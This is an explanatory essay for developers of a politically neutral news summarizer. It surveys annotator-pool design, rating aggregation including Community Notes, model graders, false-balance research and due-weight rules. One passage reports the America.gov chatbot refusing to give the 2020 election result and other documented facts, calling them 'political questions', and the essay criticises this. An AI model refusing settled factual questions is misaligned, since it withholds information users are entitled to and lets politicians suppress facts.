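The format of the question also affects what people notice. When Feroz and Kunst showed 100 conservatives original and softened MSNBC headlines side by side, the participants rated the softened ones slightly less biased against conservatives (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100). But Republicans who saw only one version of each headline trusted the softened ones no more than the originals. Preference pairs can reveal differences that someone reading a single summary wouldn't notice or care about, so a developer who uses them should also ask some annotators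 to rate summaries one at a time.

### How Americans rated 24 models

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of perceived slant in AI answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, including gun control, tariffs and school vouchers. Participants compared anonymous answers in pairs. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says they were asked which answer was more biased, whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

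Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

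Average slant scores varied by model, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and people saw a slant towards Democrats on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people saw a slant towards Democrats on six topics, towards Republicans on three and towards neither on 21. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, describes a later run with models released by the late summer of 2025, in which Grok had the strongest left slant. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

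Democrats mostly saw the same left-leaning slant that Republicans saw, but less of it. The hostile media effect alone should have led Democrats to see a slant towards Republicans. The raters' politics seems to have affected how much slant they saw more than its direction, so the answers themselves probably leaned left. The answers were anonymous, so a company's reputation can't explain the result, although people may expect any AI to lean left.

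Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to be neutral. People, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and people were more willing to trust the answers. When asked whether to abolish the death penalty, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw this as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. In the later run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people saw as unslanted.

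The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". A summarizer rewarded for perceived neutrality might learn to do little more than add those words. For example, "The council voted on a complex issue with strong feelings on both sides" would probably offend nobody but tells the reader almost nothing. Hall also warns that what users find neutral may be factually wrong. The study's questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, so its results can't show how people would rate a summary that states an unwelcome fact.

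### Choosing a winner from the same ratings

Suppose nine annotators, three from each political group, rate the three council summaries from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a vote that the summary is fair.

| Summary | Left | Centre | Right | Votes for "fair" | Average | Lowest group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | **6 of 9** | 3.00 | 1.00 |
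| Study | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 5 of 9 | **3.89** | 2.33 |
| Two-views | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 5 of 9 | 3.56 | **3.33** |

**Majority vote** passes all three summaries. The riot summary gets the most votes, even though every left-leaning annotator gave it the lowest possible score. The result depends heavily on who is in the pool. With twice as many left-leaning annotators giving the same ratings, the riot summary would get 6 votes out of 12 and the study summary would win with 8. If only right-leaning annotators find a phrase loaded, they normally can't form a majority in a pool like MBIC's, so the dataset will record the phrase as impartial.

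**Averaging** reflects how strongly people feel, and it picks the study summary because the left's enthusiasm outweighs the right's doubts. Doubling the number of left-leaning annotators raises that summary's average to 4.17. Doubling the number of right-leaning annotators instead makes the two-views summary win, 3.58 to 3.50. A developer who hadn't recorded the annotators' politics couldn't tell that the makeup of the pool had decided the result.

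A developer can also **keep the full distribution** and store every rating with the annotator's group. This doesn't produce a winner, but it shows that the study summary divides people and the two-views summary doesn't. The developer can change the rule later without collecting new ratings, or train a grader to predict each group's ratings separately. An unbalanced pool still skews the totals, though the developer can use the group labels to reweight them. But if three right-leaning annotators have to count as six, a careless annotator's mistakes in that group also count twice.

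With a **chosen jury**, the developer decides how many seats each group gets and fills them from the pool. An imbalance in the pool then matters only if a group has too few people to fill its seats well. But the choice of seats can decide which summary wins. If each group has equal seats and the jury averages its ratings, the study summary wins. Without the centre seats, the study and two-views summaries tie at 3.67. If the right then gets twice as many seats as the left, the two-views summary wins. The developer has to make this choice openly, though, and can be asked to defend it.

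**Bridging** rewards approval from groups that usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied it to statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A simple version ranks each summary by its lowest average rating from any group, which picks the two-views summary. This is close to the version of maximum equal approval that maximizes approval on the less satisfied side. Adding left-leaning annotators who share their group's views doesn't change any group's average, but a small group's average is less precise.

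### How Community Notes does it

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. It doesn't ask anyone about their politics. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that user *u* will probably give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

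- μ is the general tendency of users to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this user is.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the program learns from the ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains after the program has allowed for everything else.

If a note's support comes from users who usually agree with each other, the program can attribute the ratings to their shared viewpoint and keep *i*ₙ low. The program penalises large values of *i* five times as heavily as large values of *f*, which makes this outcome more likely. X shows a note to the public when *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, rates it unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and requires more ratings for anything in between.

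This method is less strict than ranking by the lowest group average, because one side's high ratings can make up for the other side's low ones. For the council summaries, suppose we place the left at +1, the centre at 0 and the right at −1, and fit a straight line to each summary's ratings. If we ignore penalties, *i*ₙ corresponds to the line's height at 0. In the balanced pool, that height equals the ordinary average, so the study summary ranks first again. Doubling the number of left-leaning annotators raises its average from 3.89 to 4.17 but lowers the line's height at 0 only to 3.85, so the method corrects for an unbalanced pool.

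On X, the publication threshold makes the method stricter than the formula alone. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so a note that one side always finds helpful and the other never does can average only 0.5 across two equal camps, and the formula attributes part of that average to μ. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a note needs high predicted ratings from both camps to pass the threshold. A developer who only picks the best of four summaries has no threshold, and would need to add one or score each summary by its lowest group average.

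Copying X's settings would cause other problems. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on *i*ₙ works like giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero, so a summary with nine real ratings would lose roughly half its score. Of the 529,847 notes the study plotted that had failed only the 0.40 threshold, 33.7 percent would pass if they kept receiving ratings of the same quality. The formula also assumes two opposing camps on one scale, so for the council vote it would obscure the views of residents who want cooperation only in cases of violent crime.

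The algorithm also needs a lot of data. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced it, used only notes with at least five ratings and users who had rated at least ten notes. With a few hundred paid annotators, asking about their politics is simpler and probably more reliable.

### Model graders: consistent but not necessarily right

Anthropic compared the main model grader for its paired-prompt test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 94 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar evaluation. Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

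Those agreement percentages aren't corrected for chance. The six models in Anthropic's test averaged 89.5 percent on even-handedness. If two graders each passed 89.5 percent of pairs at random, they would agree about 81 percent of the time. If the checked pairs resemble the whole test, 92 percent agreement would mean a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.57, which is respectable but much less impressive than 92 percent sounds. The human figure can't be corrected this way because Anthropic didn't publish how often the human graders passed a pair.

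Consistent ratings can also be wrong. A grader that passed every summary that had no loaded wording would always agree with a copy of itself, but both would miss selection bias. Different models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and apply the same written instructions. People disagree partly because they have different values, and a single model's score hides that disagreement.

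In one example from Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, and its even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one side got better evidence and a clearer presentation. Claude failed these pairs. Part of the gap may come from the different ways the two graders produced their scores, but Anthropic suggests that they also weighted parts of the same instructions differently.

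Claude's grades fit Anthropic's definition better, because it requires similar depth and strength of evidence. A developer with a different definition might prefer GPT-5's grades. High overall agreement between the graders doesn't show which grades are better, since most pairs are easy and the graders differ on the ones that separate a good model from a poor one. The grader's instructions for the council test should state that a pair fails if one story gets a full summary and its mirror image gets only "the vote has proved controversial".

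Comparisons of model graders with people give mixed results. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o's television scores correlated at 0.92 with those of trained coders. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) averaged the scores of three model graders on 100 chatbot answers and found a correlation of only 0.626 with three human volunteers. The researchers had chosen the answers on which the model graders disagreed most. Summaries of the council vote differ less in slant than cable news does, so they would probably be closer to this harder case.

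Models have also been poor at predicting how partisans react. Feroz and Kunst repeated their headline experiments with simulated readers, giving six OpenAI models the profiles of real participants. The simulated Republicans, unlike the real ones, responded well to the softened headlines. Three models wrongly predicted a liberal backlash against the more heavily rewritten headlines. All six also wrongly predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political group. The newest of these models was GPT-5, so current ones may do better, but a developer shouldn't replace human approval ratings with simulated ones without checking them against human ratings.

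Researchers can check a model grader in several ways. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in answers about international conflicts, used a second grader, hid the countries' names from both graders, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the graders' scores. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. For the council story, a developer could replace "police union" and "immigrants' group" with "group A" and "group B" and see whether the grades change. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* chose its graders partly because they differed in political leaning, which made them less likely to share a bias.

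Comparing two sets of summaries is safer than trusting any one score. If a grader rates everything half a point too far to the left, the error affects both sets equally and cancels out. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model rate answers on a seven-point scale, without telling them which answers ChatGPT had personalized for the user. Personalization increased the difference between answers by roughly 0.1 points. Neither grader could reliably detect such a small difference in a single answer, but an average over many answers can reveal it.

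### Should companies grade their own models?

Hall argues in Free Systems that AI models shouldn't rate their own slant. A model may be unable to detect a slant that it shares, and Hall's research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Hall also argues that the public would have little reason to trust a model's ratings of itself, even if they were accurate.

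Anthropic replies that other graders gave broadly similar results, and that anyone can rerun the test because the prompts and grading instructions are public. In its checks, scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. Claude also gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores for even-handedness than it gave either Claude model, which is hard to explain by simple favouritism.

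This does more to address the suspicion that Claude inflated its own scores than to address the rest of Hall's criticism. GPT-5 graded using Anthropic's instructions, and participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study saw a left slant in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two graders with the same slant could both rate an answer as fair when many conservatives would call it unfair. Finding out whether that has happened requires ratings from people on both sides.

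The developer should compare the grader's scores with each side's ratings separately. If the scores correlate at 0.8 with left-leaning annotators' ratings but at 0.4 with right-leaning annotators' ratings, the overall correlation could still look acceptable in a pool with twice as many left-leaning annotators. Training on that grader would push the summarizer towards the left's idea of a fair summary.

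## Deciding how much weight each side gets

Ratings from both sides can show a developer that readers find a summary unfair, but they are a poor guide to how much weight the 12-city study and the police union's prediction deserve. Most raters won't have read the study, and raters tend to like even treatment. In the 2026 experiment by Stray and colleagues, the answers that won most often gave each side one short paragraph. That format suits questions about values, but it can mislead readers about the evidence when evidence can answer the question.

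### How equal space produces false balance

An equal-space rule produces false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided, because it fixes each side's share regardless of the evidence. If 97 of 100 scientists hold one view and three hold another, the rule gives each view 30 words of a 60-word passage. A reader who knows nothing else about the subject may think scientists are evenly divided.

The rule also rewards anyone who can supply a second side. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a draft plan by industry opponents of climate policy that leaked to the press in 1998. The drafters wanted to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. They would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. They didn't have to persuade other scientists, as long as reporters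 felt obliged to quote someone from each side. A summarizer that searches the web is vulnerable to the same tactic, because a group can publish as many pages as it likes.

### Climate change in the newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff studied how American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They sampled 636 news stories from four leading papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and 340 of these dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

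| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

They compared the stories with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, and judged that those in the second row came closest. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised human causes. From 1990 evenly balanced stories became the most common kind, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. The panel grew more confident about human causes over the same period, so the coverage moved away from the science.

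Boykoff and Boykoff cite an earlier description of balance as "a surrogate for validity checks", because a reporter without the time or expertise to check a claim can instead quote someone who disputes it. A model summarizing a single article is in a similar position, since the article may quote two experts without indicating which of them speaks for most of the field.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories on what to do about warming. Of these, 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones, which they counted as bias too. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem, but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. This is a good objection, because two people can accept the same estimate of future warming and still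 disagree about a fuel tax if they weigh its costs differently. A summarizer therefore has to weight each claim in a story separately instead of applying one ratio to the whole story.

False balance about the causes of warming later became much rarer. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with causes, 90 percent matched the scientific consensus, 5.6 percent were falsely balanced, and 4.2 percent denied or played down the human role. Three conservative outlets or pairs of sister papers did significantly worse than the rest. The sample included letters and opinion pieces, which the 2004 study had left out, so comparing the two doesn't measure the decline exactly. But false balance does seem to have declined, and McAllister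 and colleagues point out that other researchers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem. A developer who collects news stories as examples of neutral writing should check their dates, because climate stories from the 1990s would teach a model false balance.

### What balanced reports do to readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested how balanced coverage affects readers, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link, only claims against, only claims for, or unrelated material. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine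 controversy* (2013), found that a balanced article also made readers less willing to vaccinate any future children.

Those readers had only the article to go on. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, set a harder test by telling people exactly how many experts were on each side. Each of 402 Americans saw one statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of economists had voted on it. The panel nearly agreed on two of the four statements. On one, 93 percent accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 percent rejected it. The panel was split on the other two. On one of these, 38 percent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

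Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. The comments added no information about how many economists held each view. Even so, on statements where economists nearly all agreed, these participants saw less agreement among the experts and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements where economists were split.

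The distortion was modest. In a related set of experiments, Koehler asked people to estimate films' overall review scores from counts of positive, mixed and negative reviews. In the experiment with the largest effect, people who saw only the counts gave acclaimed films an average of 88.9 out of 100 and mediocre ones 53.8. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst lowered the average for acclaimed films to 84.0 and barely changed the average for mediocre ones, which was 53.5, so people could still easily tell the two kinds of film apart.

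Two smaller findings bear on how to write a summary. When Koehler replaced the extreme excerpts with two typical ones, people saw more agreement among the critics than did people given only the counts. A summarizer that picks the sharpest quotation from each side will make a dispute look more even than it is. In the economics experiment, participants who read the agreeing expert first were more willing to base policy on the panel's view (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale), although the order didn't change how much agreement they saw.

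### What reduced the effect

Imundo (2021) ran three experiments on climate change with the psychologist David Rapp. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian had expertise. But estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement of where most experts stood, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the researchers as suggesting that journalists could use such statements to report fringe voices without making a consensus look like a controversy.

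This result can be consistent with Koehler's finding that participants were misled even with a precise count in front of them. Koehler gave everyone the count and tested the effect of adding quotations, while Imundo and Rapp tested the effect of adding a statement of the weight. Such a statement can help a great deal even if a pair of opposing quotations still does some harm. A plain sentence may also be easier to absorb than a table of percentages.

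Quoting five experts against one seems to be a weak way to convey that a field largely agrees. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports experiments in which 887 participants, nearly all of them students, watched a mock television discussion about vaccinating against an invented disease. Five advocates of vaccination against one opponent protected viewers' attitudes no better than three against three, even when all six spoke. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand reduced the damage to their willingness to vaccinate in both experiments that tried it, and a direct reply to the opponent's claims reduced it by more. The total number of arguments stayed the same throughout, so the experiments tested the number of voices and not the amount of space.

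A sentence about expert agreement seems to inform readers of what experts think much more than it persuades them, which may reassure developers who worry that including one is itself persuasion. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that, among 10,527 participants, a message about the consensus substantially corrected misperceptions of it (by about half a standard deviation) but raised people's own belief in climate change only slightly.

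None of these experiments used AI summaries, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. They still support using one sentence to say where the evidence lies before deciding exactly how many words each side gets.

### Working rules for due weight

The BBC requires its journalists to treat controversial subjects with "due impartiality". "Due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme, so the rule has never required equal time. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised the general standard but found that the BBC had applied the rule too rigidly and given too much attention to marginal opinions. As Koehler notes, the BBC began running workshops on the problem, and in 2014 the Trust stressed the need to establish where "the weight of scientific agreement"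 lies and make it clear to audiences.

The problem was less the rule itself than that an editor on a deadline had to decide what "due" meant. If a rubric for judging whether each side received due weight also leaves the term undefined, a model grader will apply whatever standard it learned elsewhere.

Wikipedia's more specific rule is that editors give each significant viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or among editors. A view that only a tiny minority holds gets no space in a general article. People can check whether an article follows this rule if they agree on which sources are reliable, but on many political subjects they don't. The rule also assumes a long article, since a view with 3 percent support would get only about one word in a forty-word summary.

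Weight-of-evidence reporting works better for short texts. The communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody, whom Koehler quotes, asks reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. They don't have to decide who is right. Both views can appear, even at similar length, as long as the reader also learns that most experts in the field support one of them. A summarizer working from one partisan article often can't tell which view that is, and should then attribute each claim and leave out any statement about what experts in general believe.

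### "Level of acceptance and evidential support"

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has its own due-weight rule. When a topic has several competing positions, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule does not specify whose acceptance counts or what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

Public acceptance and scientific evidence conflict over genetically modified food. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 37 percent of American adults said it was generally safe to eat and 57 percent said it was unsafe. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88 percent said it was safe and 11 percent unsafe. If a summary has 100 words for the two views, dividing them in proportion to public opinion gives 39 words to the view that the food is safe. Using the scientists' opinion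 as a stand-in for the evidence gives that view 89 words. Averaging the two gives it 64, which matches neither the public's split nor the scientists'.

Another part of the Spec can resolve this. For factual questions, it tells the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, so evidence should decide how much weight each side gets on safety. Acceptance then matters for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether shops should have to label the food. Boykoff and Boykoff blurred this distinction. This reading of the Spec is reasonable, but a grader might not reach it without help, because news stories mix the two kinds of question. A senator who says "people have a right to know what's in their food" is making an argument about labels that depends only partly on whether the food is safe.

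A developer could replace the single sentence with two instructions. On claims that evidence can test, the summary should report which way the evidence points and how strong it is. On questions about what to do, it should give the main reason behind each position that has substantial support. A summary about food safety can still include public opinion as a fact about the public, for example that most Americans doubted the food was safe while most scientists did not.

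### The origin of COVID-19

Weighting by expert consensus can exclude or dismiss a minority view that later gains support. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus did not have a natural origin. A paper in *Nature Medicine* the next month described every laboratory scenario as implausible. Many news organisations treated the idea of a laboratory accident in Wuhan as fringe, and for several months in 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. A summarizer that relied on prominent experts' public statements would have left out the laboratory hypothesis or called it debunked.

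In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19. By early 2025, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural one.

The minority view, that Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, gained respectability after 2020, but later assessments still favoured a natural origin. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the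 information the group had requested. A summary that gave the two explanations equal space would have misrepresented what virologists thought in 2020, and it would also misrepresent these later findings.

The mistake in 2020 was to treat agreement among experts as a measure of how much they knew. The consensus on climate change rests on decades of independent measurements, whereas the agreement about the virus's origin rested on a few weeks of work, much of it on the virus's genome. Nobody had found an infected source animal or examined the laboratory's records. A summary could have reported both the agreement and the gap in the evidence, without needing a later correction: "Most virologists who have commented think the virus spread from an animal, but nobody has identified the source."

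Weighting each version of a minority view separately also helps. "Scientists built the virus as a weapon" and "a researcher caught a natural virus at work" are different claims with different evidence, and much of the early coverage dismissed them together.

A language model's information about expert opinion dates from its training data, so a model trained on text from 2020 could still be calling the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin debunked years later. For an ongoing dispute, the summarizer should base its account of expert opinion on recent sources and give the date.

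### The 12-city study and the union's prediction

The council story has one study, one forecast from an organisation that opposed the vote, and no expert consensus to report. Evidence can show whether crime rises after such votes, so each side's weight should depend on the evidence for it.

The study deserves more weight than the union's prediction because it is based on what happened in cities that had already held such votes. But it is a single study, and those 12 cities may differ from this one. The union's members know the city, so their prediction is worth reporting, but not as a finding.

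A writer who wants to look balanced might open with "Experts disagree about whether the vote will increase crime." Nothing in the story supports that, since the union's prediction doesn't show that researchers are divided. The opposite error is "Research shows that crime will not rise, despite the police union's claims", which turns one study of other places into a certainty about this one. Weight-of-evidence reporting gives something plainer:

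> A study of 12 other cities found no change in crime after similar votes. The police union predicts that crime will rise in this one.

The finding comes first because it is the stronger evidence. "Found" and "predicts" distinguish the study's result from the union's forecast, and "other cities" and "this one" make the study's limit clear without a separate caveat. The sentences are 14 and 11 words long, so a word count would show nearly equal space but not the difference in weight. A grader would do better to check whether the summary presents the study as a finding about particular cities and the prediction as the union's own. The sentences should also change with the evidence. If five more studies had reached the same result, the first sentence should mention them, and if the union had published figures from a city where crime rose, the second should include those figures.

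## Handling conflicts between neutrality and accuracy

The two sentences about crime are accurate, and neither side has much reason to call them unfair. Other parts of a story are harder to word, because every available name for a group may offend someone, an accurate sentence may embarrass one side, and the most neutral-sounding wording may hide who did what. A model trained to be both accurate and neutral will end up favoring one aim over the other in these cases, so the developer should decide beforehand which takes priority.

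### Names that one side rejects

After Hamas gunmen attacked southern Israel in October 2023, British ministers and newspaper columnists asked why the BBC didn't call them terrorists. The BBC correspondent John Simpson replied in *Why BBC doesn't call Hamas militants 'terrorists'* that "terrorist" is a loaded word that people use about groups they disapprove of morally. BBC journalists quote others who use it, and they report that the British government has condemned Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but they don't use it in their own voice. Simpson says the BBC kept to this policy when the IRA was bombing Britain. During the Second World War, it told broadcasters not to call the Nazis evil.

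A grader could easily check this rule, because the word "terrorist" is either attributed or not. The BBC enforces it too. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, reports that the BBC's complaints unit ruled against a presenter who had called Hamas a terror group. But Press Gazette points out that Hamas is a banned terrorist group under British law, so in Britain the word is a legal description as well as a moral one, and leaving it out can look like a judgement in Hamas's favour.

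The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, took a different approach in 2013, when it dropped "illegal immigrant" from its Stylebook, an influential guide for journalists. According to Colford, in *'Illegal immigrant' no more*, the AP wanted "illegal" to describe only an action, such as living in a country illegally, not a person. It had already rejected "undocumented" as imprecise, because someone may have many documents but not the ones required for legal residence. The new entry also told reporters to attribute any statement that people had broken immigration law and, where possible, to specify how someone entered the country.

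The AP defended this as a gain in accuracy, but critics saw it as taking sides. HeraldNet's opinion piece *From the AP Stylebook* argued that the change would delegitimize people who wanted tougher enforcement and erase the distinction between legal and illegal immigrants. The second complaint is weak, since "living in the country illegally" keeps the distinction. Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014) found that newsrooms still had no consensus more than a year later.

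Some evidence supports the first complaint. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, compared places where the local media relied heavily on AP copy with places where they relied on it less, before and after the ban. People exposed to the ban through their local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, and it didn't extend to other issues. The comparison doesn't show whether the new wording lowered support for these policies or the old wording had been raising it, because every version of the news used some term for the people it described.

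The AP distinguishes between people and actions, so it would allow "terrorist attack" but not "terrorists", whereas the BBC would want both terms attributed. For a summarizer, attribution suits words that mainly express a judgement. Describing the action works better when the word also contains a fact readers need, such as someone's legal status.

Some place names, unlike terms for immigrants, are set by someone with the authority to choose them, so a third solution is to follow that authority. In January 2025 the AP adopted Mount McKinley, the name President Trump had restored to Denali, but kept the Gulf of Mexico. According to Poynter, the AP reasoned that Trump could rename the mountain, but that the gulf's name is a global one.

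### Claims that evidence has refuted

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a website whose chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 presidential election, which Trump lost and has repeatedly and falsely called stolen. It answered that federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome, and that isolated election crimes had occurred (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

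*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next day the chatbot told Lotz "I do not provide political commentary, including election results", but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. The chatbot also refused to answer a question about what official documents say about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. By that afternoon, Lotz was getting factual answers again.

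Nobody outside the government knows why the answers changed. The headline on Weissert's report attributes the change to the White House, but experts told Lotz that several explanations were plausible. The questions may have fallen close to the chatbot's threshold for "too political", so that each reply varied by chance. The two underlying models may handle such questions differently, or the site may have reused stored answers. Hidden instructions may also have favoured the president's views.

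Whatever the cause, the refusals treated a documented result as a matter of opinion. They would fail the truth-seeking requirement in the government's purchasing order, though they might look neutral. They also give politicians an easy way to suppress a fact, since disputing it is enough to make it "political".

A news summarizer has more options than answering or refusing. Suppose it has to summarize a speech in which Trump repeats the claim:

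| Option | Summary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "Trump said the 2020 election was stolen." | Readers may think the question is open |
| Attribute and correct | "Trump said the 2020 election was stolen. Repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud." | Uses more words, and some of his supporters will call it biased |
| Leave out | "Trump spoke about elections." | Hides what a president said, which may be the news |

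Attributing the claim to Trump without saying it has been refuted is accurate in a narrow sense, because he did say it, but it presents a refuted claim in the same way as an honest difference of opinion. Leaving the claim out makes sense when it is incidental to the story, but if it is the main point of the speech, the omission keeps readers from judging him for it.

A correction is usually worth the extra words. In the vaccination experiments by Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, a direct reply to a false claim protected viewers better than a general warning about false balance. The correction should give the evidence, because readers who see only the word "falsely" have to trust the summarizer. It can also cite a source that the speaker's supporters are more likely to trust. For example, Weissert notes that Trump's own administration said the 2020 election was clean.

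A model should correct a claim only if evidence has refuted it. The police union's forecast about crime may turn out to be wrong, but nobody can refute it yet. Some writers made the mistake of treating "unproven" as "false" when they covered the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

### Wording that hides who acted

On 24 August 2020, the day after a police officer in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, the AP told reporters to avoid the phrase "officer-involved". According to HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can’t Stop Describing Police Violence As ‘Officer-Involved’ Incidents*, they should ask who did the shooting and, if they couldn't find out, tell readers so. The phrase contains no loaded words, so it would pass many neutrality tests. But it is less accurate than "a police officer shot a man", because it leaves open whether the officer fired or was hit.

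The experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues shows which kinds of vagueness matter. Each participant read one version of a story about a real police killing, and half of the participants later had their retellings of the story coded:

| Opening sentence | Retellings that said police shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
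| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | about 91% | about 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | about 90% | about 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | about 76% | about 38% |

When the text left out that the officer was the person who acted, the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible fell by 9 percentage points, and support for departmental and legal penalties fell by 7 and 8 percent. The passive voice on its own made no significant difference to how people judged the officer. A rubric should therefore check whether the reader can tell who acted, because penalising every passive verb would mark down harmless sentences.

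When people retold what they had read, they tended to copy its grammar, even a few minutes later. So a summarizer that copies "officer-involved shooting" from a police statement may pass the vagueness on to its readers, who then pass it on to others.

A test for political slant could easily miss this problem. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that the extra vagueness in stories about police killings didn't vary with a television station's ownership or political leaning. The effect was about twice as large when the person killed was reportedly unarmed, which is when a clear sentence would reflect worst on the officer.

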